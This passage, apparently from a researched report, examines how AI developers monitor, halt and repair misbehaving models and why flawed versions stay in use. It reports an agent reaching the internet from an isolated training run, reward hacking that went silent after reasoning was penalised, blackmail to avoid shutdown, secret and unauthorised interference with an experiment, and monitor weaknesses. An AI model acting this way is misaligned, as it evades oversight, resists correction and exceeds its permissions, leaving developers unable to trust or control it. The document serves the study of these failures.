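The worked example assumes that people review 1% of finished tasks. An automated monitor can examine every task while it is still running, which removes both causes of the long wait. If the monitor recognised the fault whenever it occurred, the 100 week-long tasks a day would produce about one alert a day, and the first alert could come before any task had finished.

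OpenAI described such a system in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its first stage consists of small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning, tool use and full sequence of actions. By October, OpenAI had four automated layers before a human response, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

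A single layer of detection would produce too many false alarms. Suppose 100 of the weekly tasks finish each day, each contains 10,000 actions, and a detector wrongly flags one action in 10,000. The detector would raise 100 false alarms a day. If it also caught 80% of faulty tasks, staff would have to examine about 125 false alarms for each real one. If a second model then dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, staff would get about five false alarms a day and wait an average of about a day and a half for a real alarm.

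False alarms may interrupt useful work, even when they reach only the user. OpenAI made the first monitor for its long-running model deliberately cautious, and later adjusted it to reduce unnecessary pauses.

The company estimates that monitoring an agent takes about 20% as much compute as running it. If running the agent costs $1,000, monitoring adds about $200. Unlike the cost of human review, this share could stay roughly the same as tasks get longer, since a task with twice as many steps also costs about twice as much to run.

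But judging a sequence is harder than judging each step. A monitor that reread the entire record after every step would read 55 steps' worth of text during a ten-step task and about 500,000 during a 1,000-step task. A developer can avoid most of this rereading by storing summaries, or by reviewing the full record only when a detector that uses little compute finds something suspicious. However, a summary may omit a detail needed to understand a later step, and no single step may look suspicious enough to trigger a full review.

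Monitors also miss misbehavior in work they don't cover. OpenAI had mainly monitored the uses it considered most dangerous. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who called closely watching agents' records "101 of agent monitoring". In August OpenAI extended the system to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't say what share of its total computing this work makes up. By November OpenAI was monitoring all research use of its frontier models, according to 日本時事新聞.

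### From the alert to the halt

OpenAI has given several response times, but they start at different points:

| Response | When the clock starts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Target for an alert to staff | The monitor picks up suspicious activity | 30 minutes |
| Limit for staff to rule out a serious alert before pausing the work | Staff receive the alert | 30 minutes |
| Halt of a research model's output | Somebody orders it | 35 seconds |

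None of these three standards measures time from the start of the misbehavior, so a company could still meet all of them if its monitor took three months to recognise a fault.

The first real test after August came on September 20, when an agent in a training run sent questions to an outside chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, against a target of 30, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. But the agent kept running for about two and a half hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown had failed, and the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also says that the "kill switch" failed.

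In September OpenAI took minutes to recognise what its agents were doing in outside systems, compared with 11 days in July. The longest delay in September was between noticing the problem and stopping it. OpenAI then halted the training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated the cause and added two independent blocks.

The 35-second halt, which OpenAI described in November, addresses that weakness. 日本時事新聞 reports that a central system called Control Room cuts off a model's output at the servers that run it, so the halt works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in an experiment. If Control Room breaks down, the output also stops. The halt takes 35 seconds because the servers rely on a stored permission that they recheck only at intervals. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

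These improvements are strong evidence that longer tasks don't always slow discovery. The monitor found the September agent quickly, even though it was one of a vast number running in training, where people never look at most actions. But that agent connected to the internet from a supposedly isolated system, an unusually clear violation that OpenAI could tell the monitor to look for in advance. An agent that slowly deletes the wrong backups may never do anything so clearly prohibited.

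### How well people and AI review long work

The investigations after the Hugging Face incident give some idea of how much people can review without AI. Hugging Face had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. At one minute each, that would take one person more than seven working weeks. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the company considered doing this by hand impractical and used an AI-assisted system to rebuild the timeline. Hugging Face's monitoring had detected parts of the attack as it happened but ranked the alerts too low, so nobody connected them.

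The Claude models that Hugging Face first used as reviewers refused some of the work because their safeguards didn't distinguish between studying an attack and launching one. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. A company that relies on AI to review expert work may therefore find that the best available reviewer refuses to help with the most dangerous cases.

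OpenAI used its own models to search millions of records from training and testing, more than people could have read. It found that cheating had increased during the training runs for the model mainly responsible for the break-in. Nobody had noticed the increase in time to prevent the break-in. Outside experts estimated that the computing for the investigation cost between $4 million and $15 million, Forlini reports. A large developer can afford that after a major incident, but few companies would pay it to investigate a vague suspicion.

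OpenAI also gave records from the incident to Auto-Review, a model that checks its coding agent's risky actions before they happen. In early experiments, Auto-Review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. OpenAI requires its staff to use Auto-Review by default with the coding agent, so the same conduct would have been more likely to be caught in everyday work than in the July test.

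Most of these favorable results for AI reviewers involve hindsight. OpenAI knew what had gone wrong before it searched the old records, and it improved its search for exactly that kind of behavior. Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar advantage when it found the Claude Code bug. Hindsight helps human reviewers too, and the responders who dismissed the June alert would probably decide differently now.

Some monitors also depend on what a model writes while it reasons, and Forlini notes that this isn't always an accurate account of its motives, according to research at Anthropic and elsewhere. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in their reasoning. So far OpenAI's models have mostly stated their intentions there. In the Hugging Face investigation, some tried to mislead the automatic graders,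 but they described these attempts explicitly in their reasoning, and none of the attempts OpenAI found had changed the records its monitors read.

OpenAI now tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal use. Tests on recorded incidents show whether a monitor can recognise a fault the company already knows about. The audits are a better guide to how long misconduct goes undiscovered, because they can find cases that no monitor flagged and nobody had thought to look for.

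## Stopgaps, rollbacks and retraining: what each repair can do

To fix a fault, a developer can edit the prompt, filter the model's answers, bring back an earlier version, train the current model further, or correct the training of the next one. The quick repairs don't change the model's weights, so they can't remove a fault learned in training. The slower ones can, but sometimes they only make the fault harder to see. The times below are rough estimates, based mostly on cases from 2025 and 2026.

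| Repair | What it changes | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | The standing instructions | Hours |
| Output filter | Which answers reach the user | Hours to adjust, days or weeks to build |
| Rollback | Which version answers | About a day |
| Further post-training | The current model's weights | Weeks to months |
| New data and reward signals | The next model | Months |

### Repairs that leave the weights alone

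A prompt edit needs no training and takes effect as soon as the new text reaches the servers. If the prompt caused the fault, deleting the bad line removes the cause, as when xAI removed Grok's instruction to ignore critics of Elon Musk. Adding a line only discourages the behavior when the fault is in the weights, as with the goblins in GPT-5.5. The added line also doesn't reach customers who write their own system prompts, and it can harm unrelated work, as Anthropic's word limits did in Claude Code.

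An output filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads each answer and blocks the bad ones. It works even if nobody knows the cause of the fault, and it can cover every customer whose requests pass through the developer's servers. But it also blocks some good answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others would block 9,500 harmful answers and about 100,000 harmless ones every day.

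Filters work best on faults that are visible in a single answer, such as a recipe for a poison. They are much less useful against flattery, because the same praise may be deserved in one conversation and not in another.

A rollback replaces the whole flawed version, so it too works before anyone has found the cause. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours. A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacked the fault, and it discards every improvement made since, including repairs to other faults. The later the company notices the fault, the more it loses, and after ten months it may have no earlier version that customers would accept. A rollback also doesn't remove what the flawed version has already written, such as answers that the developer has reused as training examples.

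### Retraining the current model or correcting the next

In further post-training, the developer trains the existing model on examples of better behavior or with a new reward signal. The developer then has to retest the whole model, because a change aimed at one behavior can alter others. Using this method, OpenAI took about two months to improve GPT-5's answers to people in distress. Customers who write their own prompts can benefit once they switch to the new version. But the model may learn to behave well only in situations like the examples.

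The most thorough repair is to correct the data and reward signals before training the next model. Anthropic did this between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, which came out three months later and cheated less. The latest OpenAI and Anthropic models seem to have improved further; *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a report that they are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

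This repair depends above all on a correct diagnosis. It does not help people who are still using the old model, and it can come too late for the next one if training has already begun, as happened with the goblins. A new model may also bring new faults.

Anthropic found that Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Its staff considered whether the safety training was accidentally rewarding bad behavior, whether other training had caused it, or whether the safety training had a gap. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chats without tools, while the blackmail scenario had the model acting as an agent. When staff added tools to the training chats, misbehavior in the agent tests fell substantially, even though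 the tools were of no use for the users' requests.

### Google's accidental penalty

A repair can also remove the evidence of a fault but leave the fault in place. Developers often find such evidence in a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to that reasoning. Its figures come from a small training run that was not part of any released model.

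Such a penalty can backfire. For example, a model might attempt a coding task twice and cheat both times by hard-coding the expected answer. In its reasoning for the first attempt, it writes that it will special-case the test. For the second, it writes only that it will "handle the remaining input". A grader that penalises reasoning about shortcuts gives the first attempt a low score and the second a high one. Training on these scores makes the second kind of reasoning more likely but doesn't stop the cheating.

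Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's main figures:

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| How often hacking-related terms appeared | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, which on its own would suggest that the penalty had worked. But the 26% figure is for the solutions themselves, and it suggests that the model was cheating more. The last row gives silent hacks as a share of all hacks, so it could rise even if the total number of hacks stayed the same.

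If the model had cheated 1,000 times at the start, 112 of the hacks would have been silent and 888 open. After a 26% rise in cheating, there would be 1,260 hacks, about 459 of them silent and 801 open. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only about a tenth. Hacking-related terms fell much more, which suggests that the model also used fewer or vaguer terms when it did mention a hack.

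Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The rise in cheating may have had another cause, since reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks often increases cheating anyway. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

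OpenAI had reported a similar result in March 2025, from a deliberate experiment. Its researchers penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The penalty prevented some of the cheating, but most continued, and the model learned to leave its intention out of the reasoning.

Anthropic has more than once made the same kind of mistake as Google. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes incidents in which about 8% of the records of a model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning, were exposed to the reward signal, and nobody noticed for a long time. Redwood warns that later models could partly inherit the habit if Anthropic uses the affected models' reasoning to start their training. It also says that Anthropic's risk assessments don't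 rely much on reading the reasoning, and that the incidents aren't representative of the company's safety work.

### Why a hidden fault takes longer to find next time

Suppose a coding agent cheats in ten tasks a day, and a monitor that reads its reasoning detects half of the cases. The developer will usually learn of the cheating on the first day, after about two cases. The developer then trains the agent with a penalty for reasoning that mentions cheating. The agent now cheats in eight tasks a day but never mentions it in its reasoning, so the monitor detects none of it. Only human code reviewers can still catch the cheating, and they find one case in 400. On average, the next discovery takes 50 days, during which the agent cheats about 400 times.

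The wait could be even longer in practice, because the developer believes it has fixed the fault and may stop looking. The alignment researcher John Wentworth expects trial and error to fail on hidden problems like this.

Some models may also be better than others at keeping things out of their reasoning. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the test that measures it didn't exist yet.

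### Do narrow fixes carry over?

Penalizing a model's reasoning is an unusually bad repair. Developers more often train the model on good behavior in situations like the one where it failed. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether the improvement carries over to other situations.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave models a fault and then tried to train it away. They first trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes, which earlier research had found makes a model behave badly in general, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They then trained the model on 10,000 helpful and honest answers to ordinary requests.

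On eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, the bad behavior almost disappeared. But when a system prompt asked the model to format its answers like computer code, 0.41% of the answers were bad, about ten times the rate without the prompt. Bad answers were rare in both cases, roughly ten out of about 2,400 with the prompt and one out of about 2,400 without it.

Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training made the effect much larger. This could happen to a real developer if some flawed tasks slipped into a large collection. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave bad answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 22.3% of the time with the code-style prompt. In another mixture, a fifth of the examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model never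 misbehaved when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but it did 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

A harmless-looking prompt edit can also bring a fault back. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a "malicious, evil assistant". This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to stop the bad behavior from spreading to situations where the prompt is absent. The model still misbehaved when a new prompt called it "maximally truth-seeking". It did so especially often when the prompt also encouraged it to offend politically correct people, with wording much like that xAI blamed for Grok's posts of July 2025. The same prompts caused no misbehavior in the original GPT-4.1. Outsiders can't tell whether Grok had a hidden fault of this kind, but the experiment shows how an ordinary instruction could expose one.

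Dubiński and colleagues used small training runs without reinforcement learning, so the effect might be weaker in real products. But they cite a more realistic Anthropic experiment, in which a model that had learned to reward hack then received safety training based on chats. Its misbehavior fell to zero in chat-like tests, while up to 70% of the misbehavior remained in some tests of the model as an agent.

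Kutasov and colleagues found the same weakness when they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. About 10,000 examples of the model behaving well reduced misbehavior in three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, misbehavior fell to about 3%, and more of these examples reduced it to about 1%. However, the model did not improve on broader automated audits that it hadn't been trained for, so the developer could no longer rely on the three tests to detect the wider problem.

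A quite different set of examples showed a user facing an ethical dilemma and the model giving thoughtful advice. Training on these examples reduced misbehavior in the blackmail-like tests just as much, with about 1/28 of the text. The resulting model also did best on the wider audit.

Released models fit this pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so the experiments with Sonnet 4 are the better evidence.

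Broad training doesn't always carry over either. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% by training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar idea. The company trained models on extra documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The documents affected behavior in tests close to their subject. In ordinary chat tests, both kinds improved the model about equally, so the good behavior described in the documents can't explain the improvement. In tests of agents, neither kind made any difference. The two studies used different documents, models and tests, any of which could explain why their results differ.

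### Checking whether a repair is real

The easiest way for staff to check a stopgap is to delete the new prompt line from a test copy or switch off the filter. If the fault returns, they know it is still in the model. They can't undo retraining so selectively, so they need other checks.

One way to check a repair is to use tests that differ from the ones used to make it. A model can give the right answer for the wrong reason, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a well-known program that learned to play a video game. The program earned rewards for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It seemed to have learned to collect coins, but it had learned to run to the right. Testing it on more levels with the coin in the same place would not have revealed this, but moving the coin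 would. For a coding agent, a similar test might be an impossible task in a new programming language, with a different way to cheat.

New tests can also reveal related faults. After Anthropic largely fixed the original blackmail problem, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for other failures in simulated workplaces in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026). They found models secretly changing code, helping a user conceal fraud, mislabeling records and coaching people to disclose confidential information. In one scenario, an AI company wanted to remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states, and the agent running the experiment had previously objected. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11 of them. None of the Claude models interfered secretly, but Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs without permission. Finding no secret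 interference in 20 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The researchers deliberately searched for scenarios that caused trouble, so the rates don't describe everyday use.

Tests should also examine the model's actions, not just what it wrote about them. Because Google measured the solutions separately from the reasoning, it could see that the penalty had backfired. If it had counted only the hacking-related terms, the run would have looked like a success.

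Developers can also check a repair by looking inside the model. Dubiński and colleagues cite research that found patterns of internal activity associated with a misbehaving persona. If such a pattern still appears after a repair, the fault may only be dormant. Anthropic has translated Claude's internal activity into readable text in cases where Claude decided not to blackmail anyone, and found signs that it suspected a test but didn't write so. Good behavior in those cases is weaker evidence that a repair worked. These methods are imperfect, and training a model not to set off an internal detector might teach it to evade the detector, just as Google's model learned to avoid certain words.

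Fresh usage data is the most realistic check on a repair, but often the slowest. Suppose a fault occurred in one conversation in 100,000 before the repair. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 300,000 conversations without a case to be reasonably sure that the rate has fallen at all. If the product has a million conversations a day and the company checks 1% of them, reaching that number takes 30 days. The count is useful only if the checkers can recognise the fault without relying on a sign that the repair removed.

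## Why flawed versions stay in use

A fix helps only people who use the fixed version. OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users off the flattering GPT-4o update in about a day because it ran the model on its own servers and chose which version users got. When customers choose the version themselves or keep their own copies, a flawed model can stay in use for months or years after a better one comes out.

### How much use remains after a fix

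Suppose N people a day use the flawed version when the repaired one comes out, and that number halves every h days. After t days, N × 2^(−t/h) people still use it. Adding up all the days after the fix gives the remaining exposure in user-days, where one user-day is one person using the version on one day:

remaining exposure = N × h ÷ ln 2

If a flawed version has one million daily users when the fix is released, and that number halves every 90 days, the remaining exposure is about 130 million user-days (1 million × 90 / ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.693). If the company had taken 30 days to find and fix the fault, the same million daily users would have added up to 30 million user-days before the fix. About four-fifths of the total exposure would therefore come after the fix.

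If the developer switches off the flawed version T days after the fix, the remaining exposure falls to the figure above multiplied by 1 − 2^(−T/h). In this example, it is about 48 million user-days with a shutdown after 60 days and about 97 million with one after 180 days.

The formula applies the same leaving rate to everyone, but the people most attached to a version tend to leave last. Suppose 1% of the million users have come to depend on the chatbot's flattery, and their number halves only every 360 days. After 360 days, they would make up about 7% of the remaining users. If the flattery harms them more than it harms other users, a count of user-days will understate the harm that continues after the fix.

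### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Old conversations automatically opened in the new model. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users had no deprecation period, meaning no time to prepare between a warning and the shutdown. The next day, after many complaints, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By August 12 all paying users could choose it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

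Free users did not get GPT-4o back, so the August removal still ended most people's use of it. OpenAI also reduced the risk for those who kept it. In late September, OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. People campaigning to keep GPT-4o then also complained that subscribers were not always talking to the model they had chosen.

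In late October Altman said that GPT-4o was harming some users, but that paying adults would keep access for the time being. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT 15 days later, on February 13. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by To Vima, estimated that the 0.1% still using GPT-4o could be hundreds of thousands of people. They were paying at least $20 a month and had to select GPT-4o from a submenu for every new chat. If 300,000 people a day used it for the 185 days from August 12 to February 13, that would be about 55 million user-days, all after OpenAI had released a model that flattered people less.

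The February date did not end all use of GPT-4o either. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives business, enterprise and education customers until April to stop using it in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. The API has later dates still:

| Where people could use GPT-4o | Last day |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free users | August 7, 2025 |
| ChatGPT, paying users | February 13, 2026 |
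| API, the version that followed ChatGPT's updates | February 17, 2026 |
| Organisations' custom GPTs | April 3, 2026 |
| API, two fixed versions from 2024 | January 14, 2027 |

The last shutdown comes 525 days after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default.

### The arguments over GPT-4o

Many people who wanted to keep GPT-4o posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 of these posts, which came from only 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One person called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow.

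*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers. Another 29% appealed to users' rights, and 28% said no other model was an adequate replacement. A post could count under two reasons. The posts came from a hashtag that mostly attracted campaigners, so the figures describe campaigners' arguments and not the views of GPT-4o's users in general.

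Some of the arguments for keeping GPT-4o were about safety. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, feared that the distress of losing it could lead to suicides. The #keep4o movement also complained, in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), that two weeks' notice was not the "plenty of notice" Altman had promised. In May 2026 the campaign asked OpenAI to restore the model or sell access to it as an add-on with a daily limit, according to the #Keep4o Community's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026).

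Critics who wanted GPT-4o retired pointed to the people it had harmed. The Human Line Project, a support group, had compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and said that most involved GPT-4o. The group's founder called the retirement overdue. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the people suing OpenAI, said the company should have acted faster.

VentureBeat describes another argument, that the campaign to keep GPT-4o was itself evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This is partly persuasive, since flattery can make people prefer a chatbot that harms them. But it doesn't prove that a particular user was wrong to prefer GPT-4o, because someone who used it to draft stories might just have liked its writing better.

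OpenAI said publicly that it retired GPT-4o because most people had moved to GPT-5.2 and it wanted to concentrate on the models they used. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had also found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain. If both reasons mattered, we can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would have retired the model for safety alone while it was still popular.

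Demand for GPT-4o also affected its successors. OpenAI said that feedback from the model's users had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and the controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A developer that tries to keep what people liked about a flawed model has to preserve the warmth while removing the flattery. OpenAI seems to have partly succeeded, since GPT-5.4 gave fewer sycophantic replies than GPT-4o in the tests by Moore and colleagues.

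Other companies' old models have admirers too. Shortly before the GPT-5 launch, people in San Francisco held a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with eulogies and a mock resurrection, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

### Why businesses pin old versions

A company that builds on a model through an API has to name either an alias, which the developer redirects to newer versions, or a dated snapshot, which stays the same. For example, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 is a snapshot of GPT-4o from November 2024. Programmers call choosing a snapshot "pinning" the version.

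Suppose an insurer uses a pinned model to label claims "urgent" or "routine", and its software looks for exactly those words. A newer model judges the claims more accurately but sometimes writes "high priority" instead of "urgent". The software doesn't recognise the phrase, so those claims go unread. To switch safely, the insurer would have to adjust its prompt and test the new model on thousands of old claims. If the new model's main improvement is that it flatters people less, the insurer gains almost nothing from the switch.

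Pinning also protects a company from flawed updates to the alias, but it blocks root repairs too.

Customers also disagree with developers about which model is better. In *Request for GPT‑4.1 Access*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer complained that GPT-5 often took several minutes to answer and went off-topic, whereas GPT-4.1 had been stable and clear. In *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, another customer compared the loss of GPT-4.5 to a guitar maker taking away a vintage guitar because a new one did better on benchmarks. These customers may be right about their own work, since a model that scores higher on average can still be worse at a particular job.

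Developers eventually force users to switch by retiring old versions. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which often cheated on difficult coding tasks, remained available until February 19, 2026, about nine months after Anthropic released the Claude 4 models, which cheated less. It may have remained available longer on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which can set their own retirement dates.

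OpenAI will shut down o3 in its API on December 11, 2026, almost 20 months after the company published METR's finding that an early version of the model cheated. Anyone who pinned o3 in April 2025 can keep using the same model until the shutdown.

A company that resells access to a model can withdraw it sooner than the developer does. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of its coding assistant, Copilot, 25 days' notice that GPT-4.1 would be removed from it on June 1, 2026. OpenAI is keeping the model in its own API until January 14, 2027, more than seven months later.

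OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It gave only three months for the last GPT-4o snapshots and didn't explain why in its notice. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its official shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity.

A longer notice period before a model is retired gives businesses time to test a replacement, but it also prolongs exposure to any fault in the old version. A developer could set the period according to the fault, allowing six months for a model that mentions goblins too often but far less for one that helps people make poisons.

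### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't stop people from using the model. By contrast, in June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a new version of its closed model o4-mini within a week of deploying it, after monitors detected a rise in flagged content, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. The developer of an open model can delete the download page and publish a corrected model, but copies people have already downloaded still work, and a new system prompt or filter on the developer's servers doesn't affect them.

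The exposure formula is hard to apply here because nobody knows N or h. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) measured downloads from Hugging Face. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million people adds one download, while an automated test that fetches the same file every night adds hundreds a year.

Even so, the totals show how widely older models have spread. These are lifetime downloads up to May 23, 2026:

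| Older model | Downloads | Newer model | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 175 million | Qwen3-1.7B | 39.4 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 million | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.5 million | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16 million |

Older models have had more time to accumulate downloads, which explains some of the difference. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and Qwen3 in April 2025. From release, the older Qwen model in the table averaged almost nine million downloads a month and the newer one about three million. But some of the older model's downloads came before its successor existed, and a person who downloaded it in 2024 may have stopped using it.

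New derivatives are better evidence of current interest, because anyone who adapts an old model is still choosing to work with it. Meta released few models in the year to early 2026, yet 11% of the new derivatives uploaded to Hugging Face in February 2026 were based on its Llama models.

Llama's popularity fell much faster on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models hosted by many companies. Its share of open-model use there dropped from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, though the zero is approximate because the data cover only the ten most used open models each month. The comparison suggests that people abandon an old model quickly when they can switch by changing a name in a menu or a line of code, and slowly when they have built something of their own on it.

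### How faults pass to descendants

People adapt open models mainly by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on their own examples, such as a hospital's medical notes. The fine-tuned model starts from the original weights, so it can keep the original's faults. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that fine-tuned models inherit the original model's weaknesses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

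Fine-tuning can also create new faults. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that even harmless training examples can weaken a model's safety limits, because the training rewards doing the task but doesn't reward keeping to the limits. If all the hospital's examples show the model answering questions, the model gets no practice in refusing them. The survey recommends repeating the same safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, since no method can yet guarantee that a well-behaved model will stay that way.

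Faults can also persist through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate answers written by a larger one. DeepSeek used its R1 model this way to train smaller Qwen and Llama models, and one of the Qwen versions had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026. A distilled model can keep faults from its original weights and learn others from the larger model's answers, much as GPT-5.5 learned about goblins from examples OpenAI reused.

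*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 derivatives of just four small open models on Hugging Face. One of the four was itself a distilled model from DeepSeek. If a developer repaired one of these four models, its derivatives would stay unchanged until someone rebuilt or patched each one, and many of their makers may have moved on to other projects. OpenAI avoids this problem with the fine-tuned models in its API by shutting them down on the same date as the model they came from.

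Open models are also close enough to the best closed ones for this to matter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

The first warnings about GPT-4o's effect on vulnerable users came about ten months after its release. If a fault in a new closed model took as long to emerge, an open model of similar ability could be in circulation for about seven months before anyone warned about the fault. The open model might have the same fault, since companies train their models in similar ways. By then, its developer could no longer withdraw the model.

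### What outsiders can do with open weights

Open weights also let people repair a model without waiting for its developer. *Safety Direction Adapter* proposes a patch that an organisation can apply to somebody else's fine-tuned model without further training. This suits a company that has found a useful model online but doesn't know exactly how its maker trained it. With a closed model, the company could only report the problem, change its own prompt or switch to another model.

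Outsiders can also study open models to look for causes of misbehavior that they can't investigate in a closed model, as Yang and colleagues did with sycophancy. Some downloads of old models come from this kind of research. Pythia-160m, a tiny model that the research group EleutherAI published with its training data and code, had 13.4 million downloads by May 2026. Few people would choose it as a chatbot, so most of those downloads probably didn't expose anyone to misbehavior.

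Closed models become much harder to study once they are retired. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the drawbacks of retiring a model. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again someday. Wu notes that the most recent dated snapshot of GPT-4o in the API is from November 2024, and that OpenAI never published one that includes the early 2025 updates that made ChatGPT act more like a friend. Researchers can no longer test how those updates changed the model, whereas anyone with a suitable computer can still run Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023.

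## Is the loop fast and accurate enough to correct AI development?

Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception. Some AI researchers see this as a warning that a training process can select for one goal and produce a mind that pursues others. Developers do find and correct a model's faults far faster and more precisely than natural selection corrects an animal's, which is a common reply to this warning. But that loop could still be too slow or too inaccurate to correct AI development.

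### How natural selection corrects a species

In natural selection, the feedback is that carriers of some gene variants leave more offspring than carriers of others. This feedback arrives once a generation and is noisy, since lightning can kill a well-adapted deer before it breeds. It also doesn't show why an animal failed to reproduce. If a deer dies without offspring, all its genes become slightly rarer, including the good ones, whether it died of poor eyesight or bad luck. Most of what the deer learned during its life is also lost.

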